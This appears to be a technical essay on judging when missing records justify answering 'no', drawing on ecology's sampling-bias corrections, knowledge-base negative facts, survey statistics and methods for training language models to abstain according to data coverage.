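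The theory also shows that 10^−87 is far too extreme, because it assumes that the 1% rate is exactly right for this region. Writers there may be less interested in jaw harps, and each further document that doesn't mention them makes that explanation more likely. Zhao shows that when the rate is uncertain, the evidence from a single context grows only with the logarithm of the number of omissions. For example, suppose the rate averages 1% but varies between regions according to a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99. The probability that none of n documents mentions jaw harps is then 99/(99 + n).

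| Documents, none with a mention | Probability if the rate is exactly 1% | Probability if the rate varies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 66% |
| 300 | 5% | 25% |
| 20,000 | about 10^−87 | 0.5% |

Silence in 20,000 documents is still strong evidence. It lowers the probability that people play the jaw harp from 50% to 0.5%, or from 90% to about 4%. Silence in 300 documents, which looked nearly conclusive, now lowers it only from 50% to 20%.

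Omissions are stronger evidence when they come from different contexts. If all 20,000 documents come from one newspaper, a single editor with no interest in folk music could explain every omission. If they come from ten sources with 2,000 documents each, and each source has its own independent rate, the probability of complete silence is (99/2,099)^10, or less than one in a trillion. Real sources share some habits, so the true probability would be somewhere between this and the figure for a single source.

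Zhao found evidence of such variation in transcripts of families talking with young children. For the same noun in the same grammatical role, some families used "a" or "the" much more than others. In adults' speech, 195 of 805 combinations of family, noun and grammatical role had no articles, compared with about 170 expected if every family had used them equally often. But a beta distribution can overstate the chance of silence. In children's speech, it predicted that 14% of random groups of 16 nouns would have no articles, whereas only 5% did.

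The account also has a counterpart to the target group in related expressions. The more often a learner hears them, the more noticeable a missing expression becomes. Zhao's simulated learner starts out 80% sure that an expression is allowed. It checks 12 times for related expressions, then fails to hear the expression itself on 16 occasions. If it never heard a related expression, its confidence falls only to 70%. If it heard one three times, its confidence falls to 27%, and if six times, to 4%.

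People also seem to consider whether there was an occasion to speak. Zhao reanalyzed five experiments in which Samara and colleagues taught small artificial languages to adults and children. Learners in each experiment all heard the same sentences equally often. For half of them, two constructions described the same kind of event, so a speaker who used one had passed up a chance to use the other. For the rest, the constructions had different meanings. The first group was more reluctant to use a familiar word in a construction where they had never heard it, by 0.85 points on a five-point scale. The experiments didn't test whether omissions count for more when they come from several contexts.

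### Inferring negative facts from peers

A version of the same method exists for knowledge bases. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that finds notable negative facts to add to Wikidata, such as that Stephen Hawking never won a Nobel Prize. The program first finds a group of Hawking's peers, for example other physicists. It then lists everything that Wikidata records about those peers and removes whatever Wikidata also records about Hawking. The remaining items are candidate negative facts, which the program ranks by how interesting they are likely to be. If at least one peer's entry lists the Nobel Prize in Physics and Hawking's doesn't, the program treats him as not having won it.

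Crowd workers checked 1,000 of these inferences and found 63% correct, 31% wrong and 6% ambiguous. Most errors came from gaps in Wikidata, because the program had checked that people record such facts about the peers but not that anyone had recorded them about the subject.

In a separate sample of 200 statements about people, 57% of the basic inferences were correct. This rose to 84% when the program also applied the partial completeness assumption, which requires another value for the same property. This check works much like a target group. Another award in Hawking's entry shows that somebody has entered awards for him, just as a sparrow record shows that a birdwatcher has been to the marsh. But with this check, the program can no longer conclude that a person has no awards at all.

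When a subject's peers have something that the subject lacks, we can infer either that the fact is false for the subject or that it is missing from the data. Razniewski and colleagues describe using the second inference to find gaps. Since most Nobel laureates have a degree, a laureate with no university listed probably has an incomplete entry.

The updating rule shows when a missing entry is probably a gap in the record and when it probably means the fact is false. Suppose 98% of laureates have a degree and Wikidata lists the university for 80% of those who do. A laureate with no university listed still has a 91% chance of having a degree. Now suppose 30% of a group of famous physicists have won the Nobel Prize and Wikidata lists 99% of their prizes. A physicist with no Nobel Prize listed has only a 0.4% chance of having won one. The rule therefore needs separate estimates from the peers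 of how often the fact is true (ψ) and how often it is recorded when true (p). The share of peers with the fact on record gives only their product.

### When the peers write about different things

In Wikidata, Albert Einstein and the actor Omar Sharif can be treated as peers because both are grouped as non-fiction writers. Arnaout and colleagues found that this produced true but useless candidate facts, such as that Einstein never won a BAFTA, a British film award, and that he was not the father of Tarek Sharif. Closer peers gave more accurate results. When the program compared people with those who had earlier held the same office or won the same prize, 91% of its inferences about people were correct, versus 81% when it chose peers by the similarity of their Wikipedia articles. But only 54% of the people in a random sample belonged to such a series of office holders or prize winners.

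For text, badly chosen peers can do more damage, because they determine the estimate of p. Suppose the 1% rate for jaw harps comes from regions where most writing on music consists of field studies of village musicians. The target region has 20,000 documents on its music, but 19,960 of them are reviews of pop concerts, which never mention jaw harps. The other 40 are field studies, and at a 1% rate, the probability that none of them mentions jaw harps is 0.67. A model that applied the 1% rate to all 20,000 documents would answer "no" very confidently without good reason.

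The reverse mistake leads to under-closure. If the peer regions produce mostly pop reviews, their overall rate might be 0.01%. Silence in 300 field studies would then seem 97% likely, and we would learn almost nothing from it. At the correct rate of 1%, the same silence would be 5% likely.

One remedy is to estimate a separate mention rate for each kind of document and multiply the resulting probabilities of silence. If the jaw harp appears in 1% of field studies and one in 100,000 reviews, the probability that none of the region's 40 field studies and 19,960 reviews mention it is 0.99^40 × 0.99999^19,960, or about 0.55.

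The objections from ecology also suggest which subjects to put in the target group. A region may have few documents about skiing because nobody writes about it or because the region has no snow. Schools, clinics and markets would be a better target group for libraries, because nearly every town has them and the local reporters and officials who write about libraries also write about them. If a town's documents rarely mention even those, the lack of any mention of a library is only weak evidence that the town doesn't have one.

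A developer can test a choice of peers by using their rates to predict how often the corpus mentions things known to exist in the region. If the rates predict 200 mentions of a drum that everyone there plays, and the corpus has three, the peers are a poor guide to what that region's writers leave out.

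## Correcting uneven sampling with weights and designed surveys

When writers in one region leave out things that writers elsewhere record, a developer needs to know why before trying to correct for it. In *Treating gaps and biases in biodiversity data as a missing data problem*, Bowler, Boyd and colleagues sort gaps in species records into three classes that statisticians use for all kinds of missing data and that also suit text.

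| Class | Example from ecology | Example from text | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random: the gap has nothing to do with the answer | Volunteers survey plants mostly at weekends | A web crawler loses a random tenth of its pages | None needed, though there are fewer data |
| Missing at random: known factors explain the gap | Few people search far from roads, and maps show every site's distance from a road | Small towns have fewer web pages, and a census gives every town's population | Take the known factors into account |
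| Missing not at random: the gap depends on the answer itself or on an unknown factor | Birdwatchers go to a marsh because somebody saw a rare bird there | Officials suppress reports of cholera outbreaks | Impossible from the records alone |

Data are "missing at random" if, among sites with the same known features, whether people searched a site is unrelated to whether the species is there. Target-group background requires the same condition. The name is confusing because it doesn't mean that people search at random.

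The class also depends on the analysis. If small towns have fewer web pages and fewer libraries, an estimate that ignores population will be too high, but one that accounts for it can be right. Bowler and colleagues therefore argue that whether a data set is biased depends on how it is used. They expect few gaps in species data to be completely random, because roads and towns affect both wildlife and the people who record it. No test can rule out the last class, since the evidence would be in the missing records.

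### Thinning and weighting

The simplest correction is thinning, which discards records from oversampled places until coverage is even. It requires only knowing where each record came from. Weighting keeps every record but counts those from undersampled places more heavily, which requires knowing how large each group is or how likely people were to sample each site.

Suppose a region has 1,000 towns, and a corpus documents some of them well enough to show whether they have a library.

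| | Large towns | Small towns |
|---|---|---|
| All towns | 100 | 900 |
| Well-documented towns | 80 | 90 |
| Well-documented towns with a library | 64 | 18 |
| Weight of each documented town | 1.25 | 10 |

Of the 170 documented towns, 82 (48%) have a library. Weighting each one by the number of towns it represents gives an estimate of 80 large towns and 180 small ones with a library, or 26% of all towns. Thinning the large towns from 80 to 10 also gives 26% on average, but it discards the data from 70 towns.

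Weighting loses some precision too, because the estimate depends mostly on the small towns. The formula that converts websites of unequal size into an equivalent number of equal ones also applies here, and it shows that the 170 towns give about as much precision as 110 equally weighted ones. The loss is much worse when a group has almost no records. If the corpus documented only one small town, that town would have a weight of 900, and the estimate would be either 8% or 98% depending on its record. Analysts can cap extreme weights or merge groups, but both bring back some of the bias. If the corpus documented no small towns, weighting could not correct for their absence.

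Neither method helps if the chance of being documented depends on the answer being estimated. Suppose that small towns with a library are three times as likely to be well documented as those without. The figures in the table would then mean that about 8% of small towns and 15% of all towns have a library, while weighting would still give 26% for all towns. Bowler and colleagues describe models for such cases, but all of them need an assumption about how documentation depends on the answer. They are most useful for showing how much the estimate changes with that assumption. If a library doubled a small town's chance of being well documented instead of tripling it, the estimate for all towns would be 18% instead of 15%.

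### Modeling where people looked

Researchers can also add sampling effort to the model as a variable, often called a bias covariate. The model learns how the records depend on both the environment and, for example, the distance to a road. To make predictions, the researchers set that distance to the same value everywhere, so the map shows roughly what people would have recorded if every site had been equally easy to reach.

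Fithian and colleagues write the density of records at a site as λ × b, where λ (lambda) is the density of the species and b is the chance that someone records any one plant. Each has its own equation:

log λ = α + βx

log b = γ + δz

Here x stands for environmental features such as rainfall, and z for features that affect the collectors, such as distance from a town. For libraries, x might be a town's population and z the number of documents about that town.

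As with the whooping crane sightings, the records alone can't separate how common a species is (α) from how readily people record it (γ), so the method can show only where the species is more common.

It also works poorly when x and z vary together. In southeastern Australia, most people live near the coast, and the difference between day and night temperatures also varies with distance from the coast. If a tree has few inland records, the model can hardly separate the effect of unsuitable temperatures from that of collectors staying away. Population would cause the same problem for libraries, because larger towns have both more libraries and more documents.

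### Adding a designed survey

A designed survey can separate λ from b. Its organizers choose the sites in advance and record absences as well as presences, so the results depend on λ but not on b. Comparing these results with the ordinary records shows how b varies.

Fithian and colleagues combined collectors' records of 36 eucalypt species with surveys of 32,612 sites. They assumed that δ is the same for every species, so a survey of one species also helps correct the records of another. With 1,000 survey sites for *Eucalyptus deanei*, the AUROC for that species was 0.811 from the survey alone, 0.855 with collectors' records of the species added, and 0.906 with the data for all 36 species. For 22 of 23 species, the pooled method came within 0.01 of the best method.

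The pooled method also ranked sites for *Eucalyptus punctata* about as well with no survey data for that species as with all of it. But the method still required some of that data to estimate how common the species was, because collectors recorded some species more readily than others.

For text, this suggests that a survey of schools and clinics could help show where a corpus underreports libraries. Finding out how many it misses would require checking at least some libraries. So far, these uses of bias covariates and pooling are inferences from ecology.

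### How much the corrections help

Bowler and colleagues compared corrections on a simulated landscape of 400 sites, in which one habitat feature affected both a species' abundance and which sites people chose. Every correction estimated average abundance better than no correction. Weighting performed best, while thinning performed worst and added the most uncertainty. All the corrections became less accurate as the available habitat data became a poorer guide to that feature.

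Results on real landscapes are more mixed. Dubos, Préau and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the effect of sample bias correction in species distribution models*, invented 21 species with known distributions in three parts of Europe and simulated heavier searching near roads and towns. They corrected for this bias by choosing more background points in accessible places. The correction improved predictions for the vast majority of combinations of species and modeling technique around Trondheim in Norway and Grote Nete in Belgium, but for fewer than 42% of them around Thau in southern France. It helped less when a species' habitat followed the roads, as intensive farmland did near Trondheim.

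Dubos and colleagues applied the same correction to 64 real species, and most of the usual performance scores barely changed. Those scores came from held-back records with the same bias as the rest, so they were a poor test of the correction.

Wightman, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Where Climate Change and Sampling Bias Collide*, found that such a test can even favor the wrong model. They modeled 698 species of Canadian vertebrates with no correction, with target-group background and with a bias covariate. The uncorrected models scored best on held-back records. When the models were tested against species lists from national parks and expert range maps instead, both corrections beat the uncorrected models, and the bias covariate did best.

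But the corrected models disagreed widely about how many species live in an average map cell:

| Method | Predicted species per cell |
|---|---|
| No correction | 18 |
| Target-group background | 46 |
| Bias covariate | 127 |

Even the best-scoring method predicted similar numbers of species in northern and southern Canada, which Wightman and colleagues consider unrealistic. The records cover only 18% of Canada's range of temperature and rainfall, compared with 62% for the United States, so the models had to extrapolate to most northern conditions.

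A developer who judges a correction on held-out web text could make the same mistake. If web pages rarely mention libraries in small towns, a model that wrongly denies that these libraries exist will agree with most of the held-out pages.

### Why more data don't cure bias

It is tempting to think that a corpus of billions of pages is too large for such problems to matter. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why size helps so little. The error of a sample average is exactly the product of three quantities:

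error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the sample includes, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the values, which measures how much they vary. The correlation ρ is between a unit's value and whether the sample includes it. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. For other samples, Meng asks how large a random sample would have the same typical error, and the answer is approximately:

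effective sample size = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Suppose half of all towns have a library, and a corpus documents 52.5% of those towns and 47.5% of the rest. It covers half of all towns, and ρ is only 0.05. The effective sample size is 1/0.0025, or 400. Estimating from the corpus would give 52.5% as the share of towns with a library, instead of 50%. That error of 2.5 percentage points is typical for a random sample of 400 towns.

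The formula doesn't include the number of towns. Mehrhoff (2017) applies it to the United States. If the correlation ρ is 0.05, matching a random sample of 400 people would take 160 million people, half the population. If ρ is 0.1, it would take 80% of the population.

Meng studied a case in which about 2.3 million Americans, or 1% of eligible voters, said how they would vote in 2016. Because responding had a correlation of about −0.005 with supporting Donald Trump, their answers were about as informative as those of 400 randomly chosen voters.

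Boyd, Powney and Pescott, in *We need to talk about nonprobability samples*, analyze volunteers' plant records from 19,419 of Britain's 229,772 one-kilometer squares. Heather grows in about 30% of all squares but only 21% of those the volunteers visited. The correlation between a square being visited and having heather was −0.058, so the visited squares estimated heather's prevalence only as accurately as 28 random squares would. This calculation assumed that volunteers never missed heather where it grew, so repeated visits to the same squares would not have improved the estimate.

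A large biased sample also gives false confidence. Boyd and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples like the volunteers' and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each. None of these intervals contained the true value, whereas 94.4% of those from random samples of 28 did. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same problem in a poll before the 2024 US election. The poll's estimates of Trump's vote were within the expected range in small states such as Vermont, but more than 10 standard deviations off in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

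Weighting helps only if it reduces the correlation. The older measure of effective sample size, which gave 110 for the 170 towns, accounts only for how unequal the weights are. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this measure ignores any bias that remains after weighting, so the true effective sample size could be far lower.

Meng's formula also has limits. Boyd and colleagues cite a survey with 250,000 responses a week that estimated COVID-19 vaccination no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. *Big data, big problems* (2021) accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination, but says it was designed to detect trends and local outbreaks, and that for deciding where to send resources it was as useful as thousands or tens of thousands of random responses a week. A bias that is the same everywhere largely cancels out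 when you compare places. In a corpus, though, the bias probably differs greatly between places, and a question about one town doesn't compare places.

### Repeating text in scarce languages

Developers of language models already use one kind of weighting, called upsampling, in which the model sees text in scarce languages more often than its share of the corpus would imply. The usual formula, which *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) sets out, raises each language's share to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a corpus has two languages with shares of 1% and 99%. With an exponent of 0.3, the scarce language's new share is:

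0.01^0.3 / (0.01^0.3 + 0.99^0.3) = 0.251 / (0.251 + 0.997) ≈ 20%

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses this exponent, which gives English 19.4% of the training text in a mixture of 12 languages and 5.7% in a mixture of 200.

If the total amount of training stays the same, going from 1% to 20% means showing the model the same text 20 times. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied how useful such repeats are in more than 2,000 training runs, mostly with a limited amount of German mixed into plentiful English. Models could benefit from up to 15–20 repetitions, after which their predictions of new German text got worse. Sedova and colleagues estimate that r passes over the text are worth this many passes over fresh text:

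1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeats lose value. If it were 10, then 20 passes would be worth about 9.5, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11. Adding more text was better than adding more repeats, even when the added text was of slightly lower quality. These models had at most 805 million parameters, so the best number of repeats may differ for larger ones.

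Upsampling can greatly improve a model's skill in a language, but it can also make the model worse in other languages. In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition project covering more than 1,600 languages, error rates in languages with little data were by far the highest without upsampling. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reports that upsampling helped languages with less data but substantially harmed those with the most, and that the developers decided against it.

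None of these studies measured knowledge of local facts, and upsampling can't add any. Weighting works for estimating the share of towns with libraries because one documented small town can stand in for nine others. But reading about the documented town 20 times won't help a model much with questions about one of those nine. Repeats may help a model recall facts that the corpus contains. They also remove singletons, so a developer should estimate the missing mass before upsampling.

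The differences between places are also too large for repeats to even out. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that the amount of text varies more than 100-fold between world regions.

### A small survey of towns

A developer could learn more about the gaps by checking a few facts on the ground. Suppose researchers choose 100 towns at random in southern Chad and 100 in a well-documented region, ask local people whether each has a library, and then search the corpus for the libraries they find. With made-up results:

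| | Well-documented region | Southern Chad |
|---|---|---|
| Towns in the survey | 100 | 100 |
| Towns with a library | 40 | 40 |
| Libraries that the corpus mentions | 38 | 6 |
| Towns with no library in the corpus | 62 | 94 |
| Of those, towns that have one | 2 (3%) | 34 (36%) |

The detection probability is 95% in the well-documented region and 15% in southern Chad. When the corpus mentions no library, "no" is a reasonable answer in the first region but not in the second. With samples this small, the 3% could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%, and the 36% from 27% to 46%, but the difference between the regions is clear. A developer who needs only the last row could save money by checking only the towns for which the corpus mentions no library.

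The survey could ask about schools, clinics and markets at the same time. If the corpus underreports all of them in the same places, results for one would help correct the others, as with the eucalypts. Developers could also use the verified answers to test models, if they kept those answers out of the training data.

The cost depends mainly on the number of groups, because 100 random towns give about the same precision in a region of 1,000 towns as in one of 10,000. Sampling 100 towns from each of ten groups would take roughly 600 hours, if each town takes half an hour of telephoning and a second person rechecks one in five. At $20 an hour, that is $12,000, before translation and management. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many towns.

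For the survey, a statistics office or similar body would have to supply a complete list of towns, since a list taken from the web would leave out places with little web coverage. The interviewers need to speak the local languages, and someone in each town has to know the answer. Local people should also help write the questions, for example by deciding whether a shelf of books in a church counts as a library. Al Ghussin and colleagues found no benchmark for 21% of their combinations of world region and cultural category, so there may be few existing questions to borrow. Nomadic herders don't appear on a list of towns, so surveying them would require help from their associations. Someone with access to the training data then has to search it for the answers.

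Even a random survey becomes biased if the towns that reply differ from those that don't. Suppose 40 of 100 towns have a library, and 32 of those answer the telephone, as do 28 of the other 60. The survey would find libraries in 53% of the towns that replied. Visiting a random 20 of the 40 towns that didn't reply would find about four libraries, which implies eight among all 40. Adding these to the 32 already found corrects the estimate to 40%. If each visit costs $100, doing the same for ten groups of 100 towns would add $20,000, more than the cost of all the telephoning.

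## Training a model to say why it has no answer

A developer with survey results for southern Chad can work out where a missing record justifies answering "no". A model has to make the same distinction while answering, usually without being able to search its training data. It can then rely only on whatever traces those data left in its internal activity.

### Recognizing a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of knowledge inside Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the rest. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features were active almost only on known names, such as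 "Michael Jordan", and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

These features also affect how the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The features came from the base model, before any chat training, so that training seems to have used a signal that was already there.

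Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default, and a familiar name switches the refusal off. It says which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer the same question about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognize. The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the model has learned nothing else about the person. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write.

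The market town in Chad could cause the same misfire. A census row and a few reports about flooding might make the town's name familiar to the model without teaching it anything about the town's public services.

### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared famous, obscure and invented names in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. There were 42 names of each kind for athletes, and as many again for cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka measured how widely activity spread across a model's neurons just before it began to answer. The results for athletes were:

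| Comparison | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Famous and invented athletes | 0.95–0.98 |
| Famous and obscure athletes | 0.97–1.00 |
| Obscure and invented athletes | 0.70–0.82 |

The last row matters most for missing records, because the model should answer "no" for an invented athlete and "too thin to say" for an obscure one. The signal separates these two much less well. Part of the remaining difference may come from the unusual spelling of invented names, so Brzezinka warns against using the signal to tell obscure things from nonexistent ones.

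Familiarity was also a poor predictor of whether a model's answers were correct. The smallest model's activity separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but a strict judge found that it described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The largest model described 19 correctly in all five. Some failures were answers cut off by a length limit, but many credited real people with invented achievements. Within the famous group, Brzezinka found no reliable way to tell correct answers from wrong ones by the spread of activity. Ferrando and colleagues had more success with a separate feature that responds to text about undisclosed information. It predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but would still miss many errors.

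One reason for the mismatch is that text about a subject repeats its name far more often than any particular fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of a famous bridge whose name appears thousands of times, but with its opening year in only a few of those mentions. Models wrongly answered 37–47% of questions about founding years, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. A stricter test of knowledge therefore helps. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) counts a person or project as recognized only if the model states a specific, true fact that it could not have guessed from the question.

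Such signals also carry over between languages, though imperfectly. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect questions with false premises, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" A classifier trained on English questions was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer.

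### Training on the model's own mistakes

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to ask it many questions with known answers, then fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) to reply "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that supervised training on abstentions can help a model abstain in more of the cases where it should, if developers apply it carefully.

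This works better for birthdays than for yes-or-no questions, where a model that knows nothing can easily guess right. In the made-up survey, the corpus mentioned no library for 94 of the 100 towns in southern Chad, but 34 of those 94 actually had one. A model that said "no" about all 94 would be right about 60. The developer would then train it to keep saying "no" about those 60 and to say "I don't know" about the other 34, although nothing in its training data distinguishes the two groups.

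The labels also don't record why the model should abstain. It learns to say the same "I don't know" about a fact that nobody wrote down and about one that it learned but failed to recall.

### Making wrong answers costly

In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, guessing is always at least as good. *TruthRL* (2025) found that training with such rewards quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero. The model kept abstaining on some questions when a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate values substantially reduced wrong answers without lowering accuracy much, particularly in larger models.

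The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the question by giving a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, its average score is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2, but its formula gives 3.)

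In the made-up survey, when the corpus doesn't mention a library, "no" is right for 97% of towns in the well-documented region and 64% of those in southern Chad. The average scores for answering "no" are:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Well-documented region | Southern Chad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.70 | −2.60 |

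At the two higher thresholds, a model does best by saying "no" in the first region and abstaining in the second. With no penalty, it should say "no" in both. Most tests of language models still work this way. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for "I don't know", and that credit was partial. For yes-or-no questions, a threshold of 0.5 or less has the same effect as no penalty, because the more likely answer is always at least 50% likely.

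The score does not depend on why an answer is likely. If 90% of comparable towns had a library, answering "yes" about a town with no records would earn 0.6 points on average at t = 0.75. That is reasonable for someone who wants the best guess, but the model earns nothing extra for mentioning that the "yes" is based on similar towns rather than a record of this one.

### Getting a model to follow the threshold

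A model trained with many different thresholds should abstain more as the threshold rises. In an earlier attempt, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, the model behaved much the same whatever threshold the prompt gave. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a step in GRPO, a popular training method. This step compares the rewards for a group of answers to one question by subtracting the group's average from each reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

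Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with four wrong answers and four abstentions. At t = 0.5, the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and 1. At t = 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are again −1 and 1, and the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty can affect training only when a group of responses contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that few groups did.

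The researchers removed the division by the standard deviation. This let the threshold affect training, but penalties near t = 1 became so large that they could dominate training. To prevent this, they multiplied all rewards by (1 − t)^b and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. This scaling doesn't change which answer is best, because every reward for a question is multiplied by the same positive number.

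The experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 30,000 questions, half in mathematics and half about facts. Across eight tests, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested at the 0.9 threshold.

Results were much worse for obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, a larger 30-billion-parameter version got only 8% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by 37 percentage points on average, the same shortfall as a model trained only to get answers right. Its overall score, which penalizes wrong answers, improved from −0.31 to −0.13. This gain must have come mainly from answering fewer questions, because the model was hardly better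 at picking out the ones it could answer. Towns with little documentation are likely to cause the same difficulty.

Another method, RLCR, trains a model to state a confidence c with each answer. The reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, so the average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.27. In He and colleagues' comparison at 30 billion parameters, RLCR was somewhat more overconfident overall than their method. On SimpleQA Verified, it scored no better than ordinary training.

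Developers can also state the payoffs in the prompt without retraining the model. *I-CALM* (2026) does this and adds instructions to be humble and truthful. Like the training methods, this approach tells a model how cautious to be but doesn't help it detect gaps in its training data.

### Feedback in several languages

In 2024, Feng and colleagues proposed a different approach for languages with little training text. The model answers a question, writes a paragraph of feedback on its answer in each of several related languages, and then decides whether to abstain.

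The feedback can be wrong, so *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) adds a test of whether to use it. For each question, the model judges its answer as true or false three times without feedback and three times with feedback in each language. If the feedback changes the proportions of true and false judgments by more than the original proportions differ from an even split, the method uses the feedback. It then takes a majority vote across languages.

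The researchers scored a decision as correct if the model kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. On two sets of multiple-choice questions in eight languages, GPT-4o decided correctly 73.8% and 75.4% of the time with the new method, compared with 72.5% and 73.0% with Feng and colleagues' method. In Telugu, the gain on the first set was larger, from 60.5% to 66%. However, ChatGPT did slightly worse on the second set with the new method than with a simpler check of whether its answers were consistent.

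Neither method involves any training. All the feedback comes from one model, so it can help with recall but can't fill a gap in the training data. The same is true of asking again in another language. The tests covered general knowledge and common sense, so they don't show how well feedback works for local facts.

### Labels that depend on coverage

To teach a model to distinguish "no" from "the data are too thin to say", a developer needs labels that depend on both the training data and the true answer. The true answers should come from outside the corpus, for example from the telephone survey of towns.

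The next step is to measure how well the corpus covers each question. *LMEnt* (2025) finds training passages in which the subject of a question and its answer appear together, even under other names, such as "the 47th president". The number of these passages is a good measure of coverage for facts that the corpus states. It doesn't help when the corpus mentions no library in a town, because the count is zero whether or not the town has one. For these cases, the developer could use the share of known libraries in similar towns that the corpus mentions, or how often it mentions schools and clinics.

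If the corpus is private, an outsider needs a rougher measure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* counts how many language editions of Wikipedia cover a subject. This count had a correlation of 0.50 with how well models recognized the subject, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

The survey would then give these labels:

| Library, according to the survey | Mentioned in the corpus | Well-documented region | Southern Chad |
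|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 38 towns: "yes" | 6 towns: "yes" |
| Yes | No | 2 towns: leave out | 34 towns: "too thin" |
| No | No | 60 towns: "no" | 60 towns: "too thin" |

In southern Chad, all 94 towns without a mention get the same label, whether or not they have a library, because the model has no evidence to tell them apart. Training it to say "yes" about the 34 that do have one would mean teaching it new facts. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that this can reduce hallucination at first and then increase it.

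For the two unmentioned libraries in the well-documented region, the corpus suggests "no" when the correct answer is "yes". Leaving them out avoids training the model on a false answer, but it also makes "no" look more reliable than it is. The developer should keep them to measure the error rate and have the model say "almost certainly not".

The 44 libraries that appear in the corpus get the label "yes" even if the model at first fails to recall them. Labeling them "too thin" would teach the model to attribute its own recall failures to a lack of training data.

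None of these training studies used labels that depend on coverage, so the procedure remains an inference from ecology. Min and colleagues' questions about conference papers have similar labels, but their prompt describes how complete the source is. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a language model to sort replies into answers, abstentions and statements that a question is unanswerable for lack of information. This sorting would help check which reason a model gave, but not whether the reason was correct.

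### One pair in full

Examples should come in pairs that ask the same question about similar places with different coverage. Suppose the corpus contains a nearly complete official list of libraries for one province of southern Chad, but no such list for the neighboring province. The developer picks a town with no library from each province.

| | Province with an official list | Province without one |
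|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this town have a public library? | Does this town have a public library? |
| Answer by telephone | No | No |
| Mentions of a library in the town | None | None |
| Comparable towns with a library | 40% | 40% |
| Existing libraries that the corpus mentions | 95% | 15% |
| Chance of a library after no mention | 3% | 36% |
| Label | No | Too thin to say |
| Reply to train | "Almost certainly not. An official list covers nearly all the libraries in this province, and this town isn't on it." | "I can't tell. I know of no library there, but most libraries in this province aren't in the records I learned from. The chance is roughly one in three." |

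The chances in the sixth row are the same as in the survey. Both cases have the same truth, country and wording, so a model can get both right only by responding to coverage.

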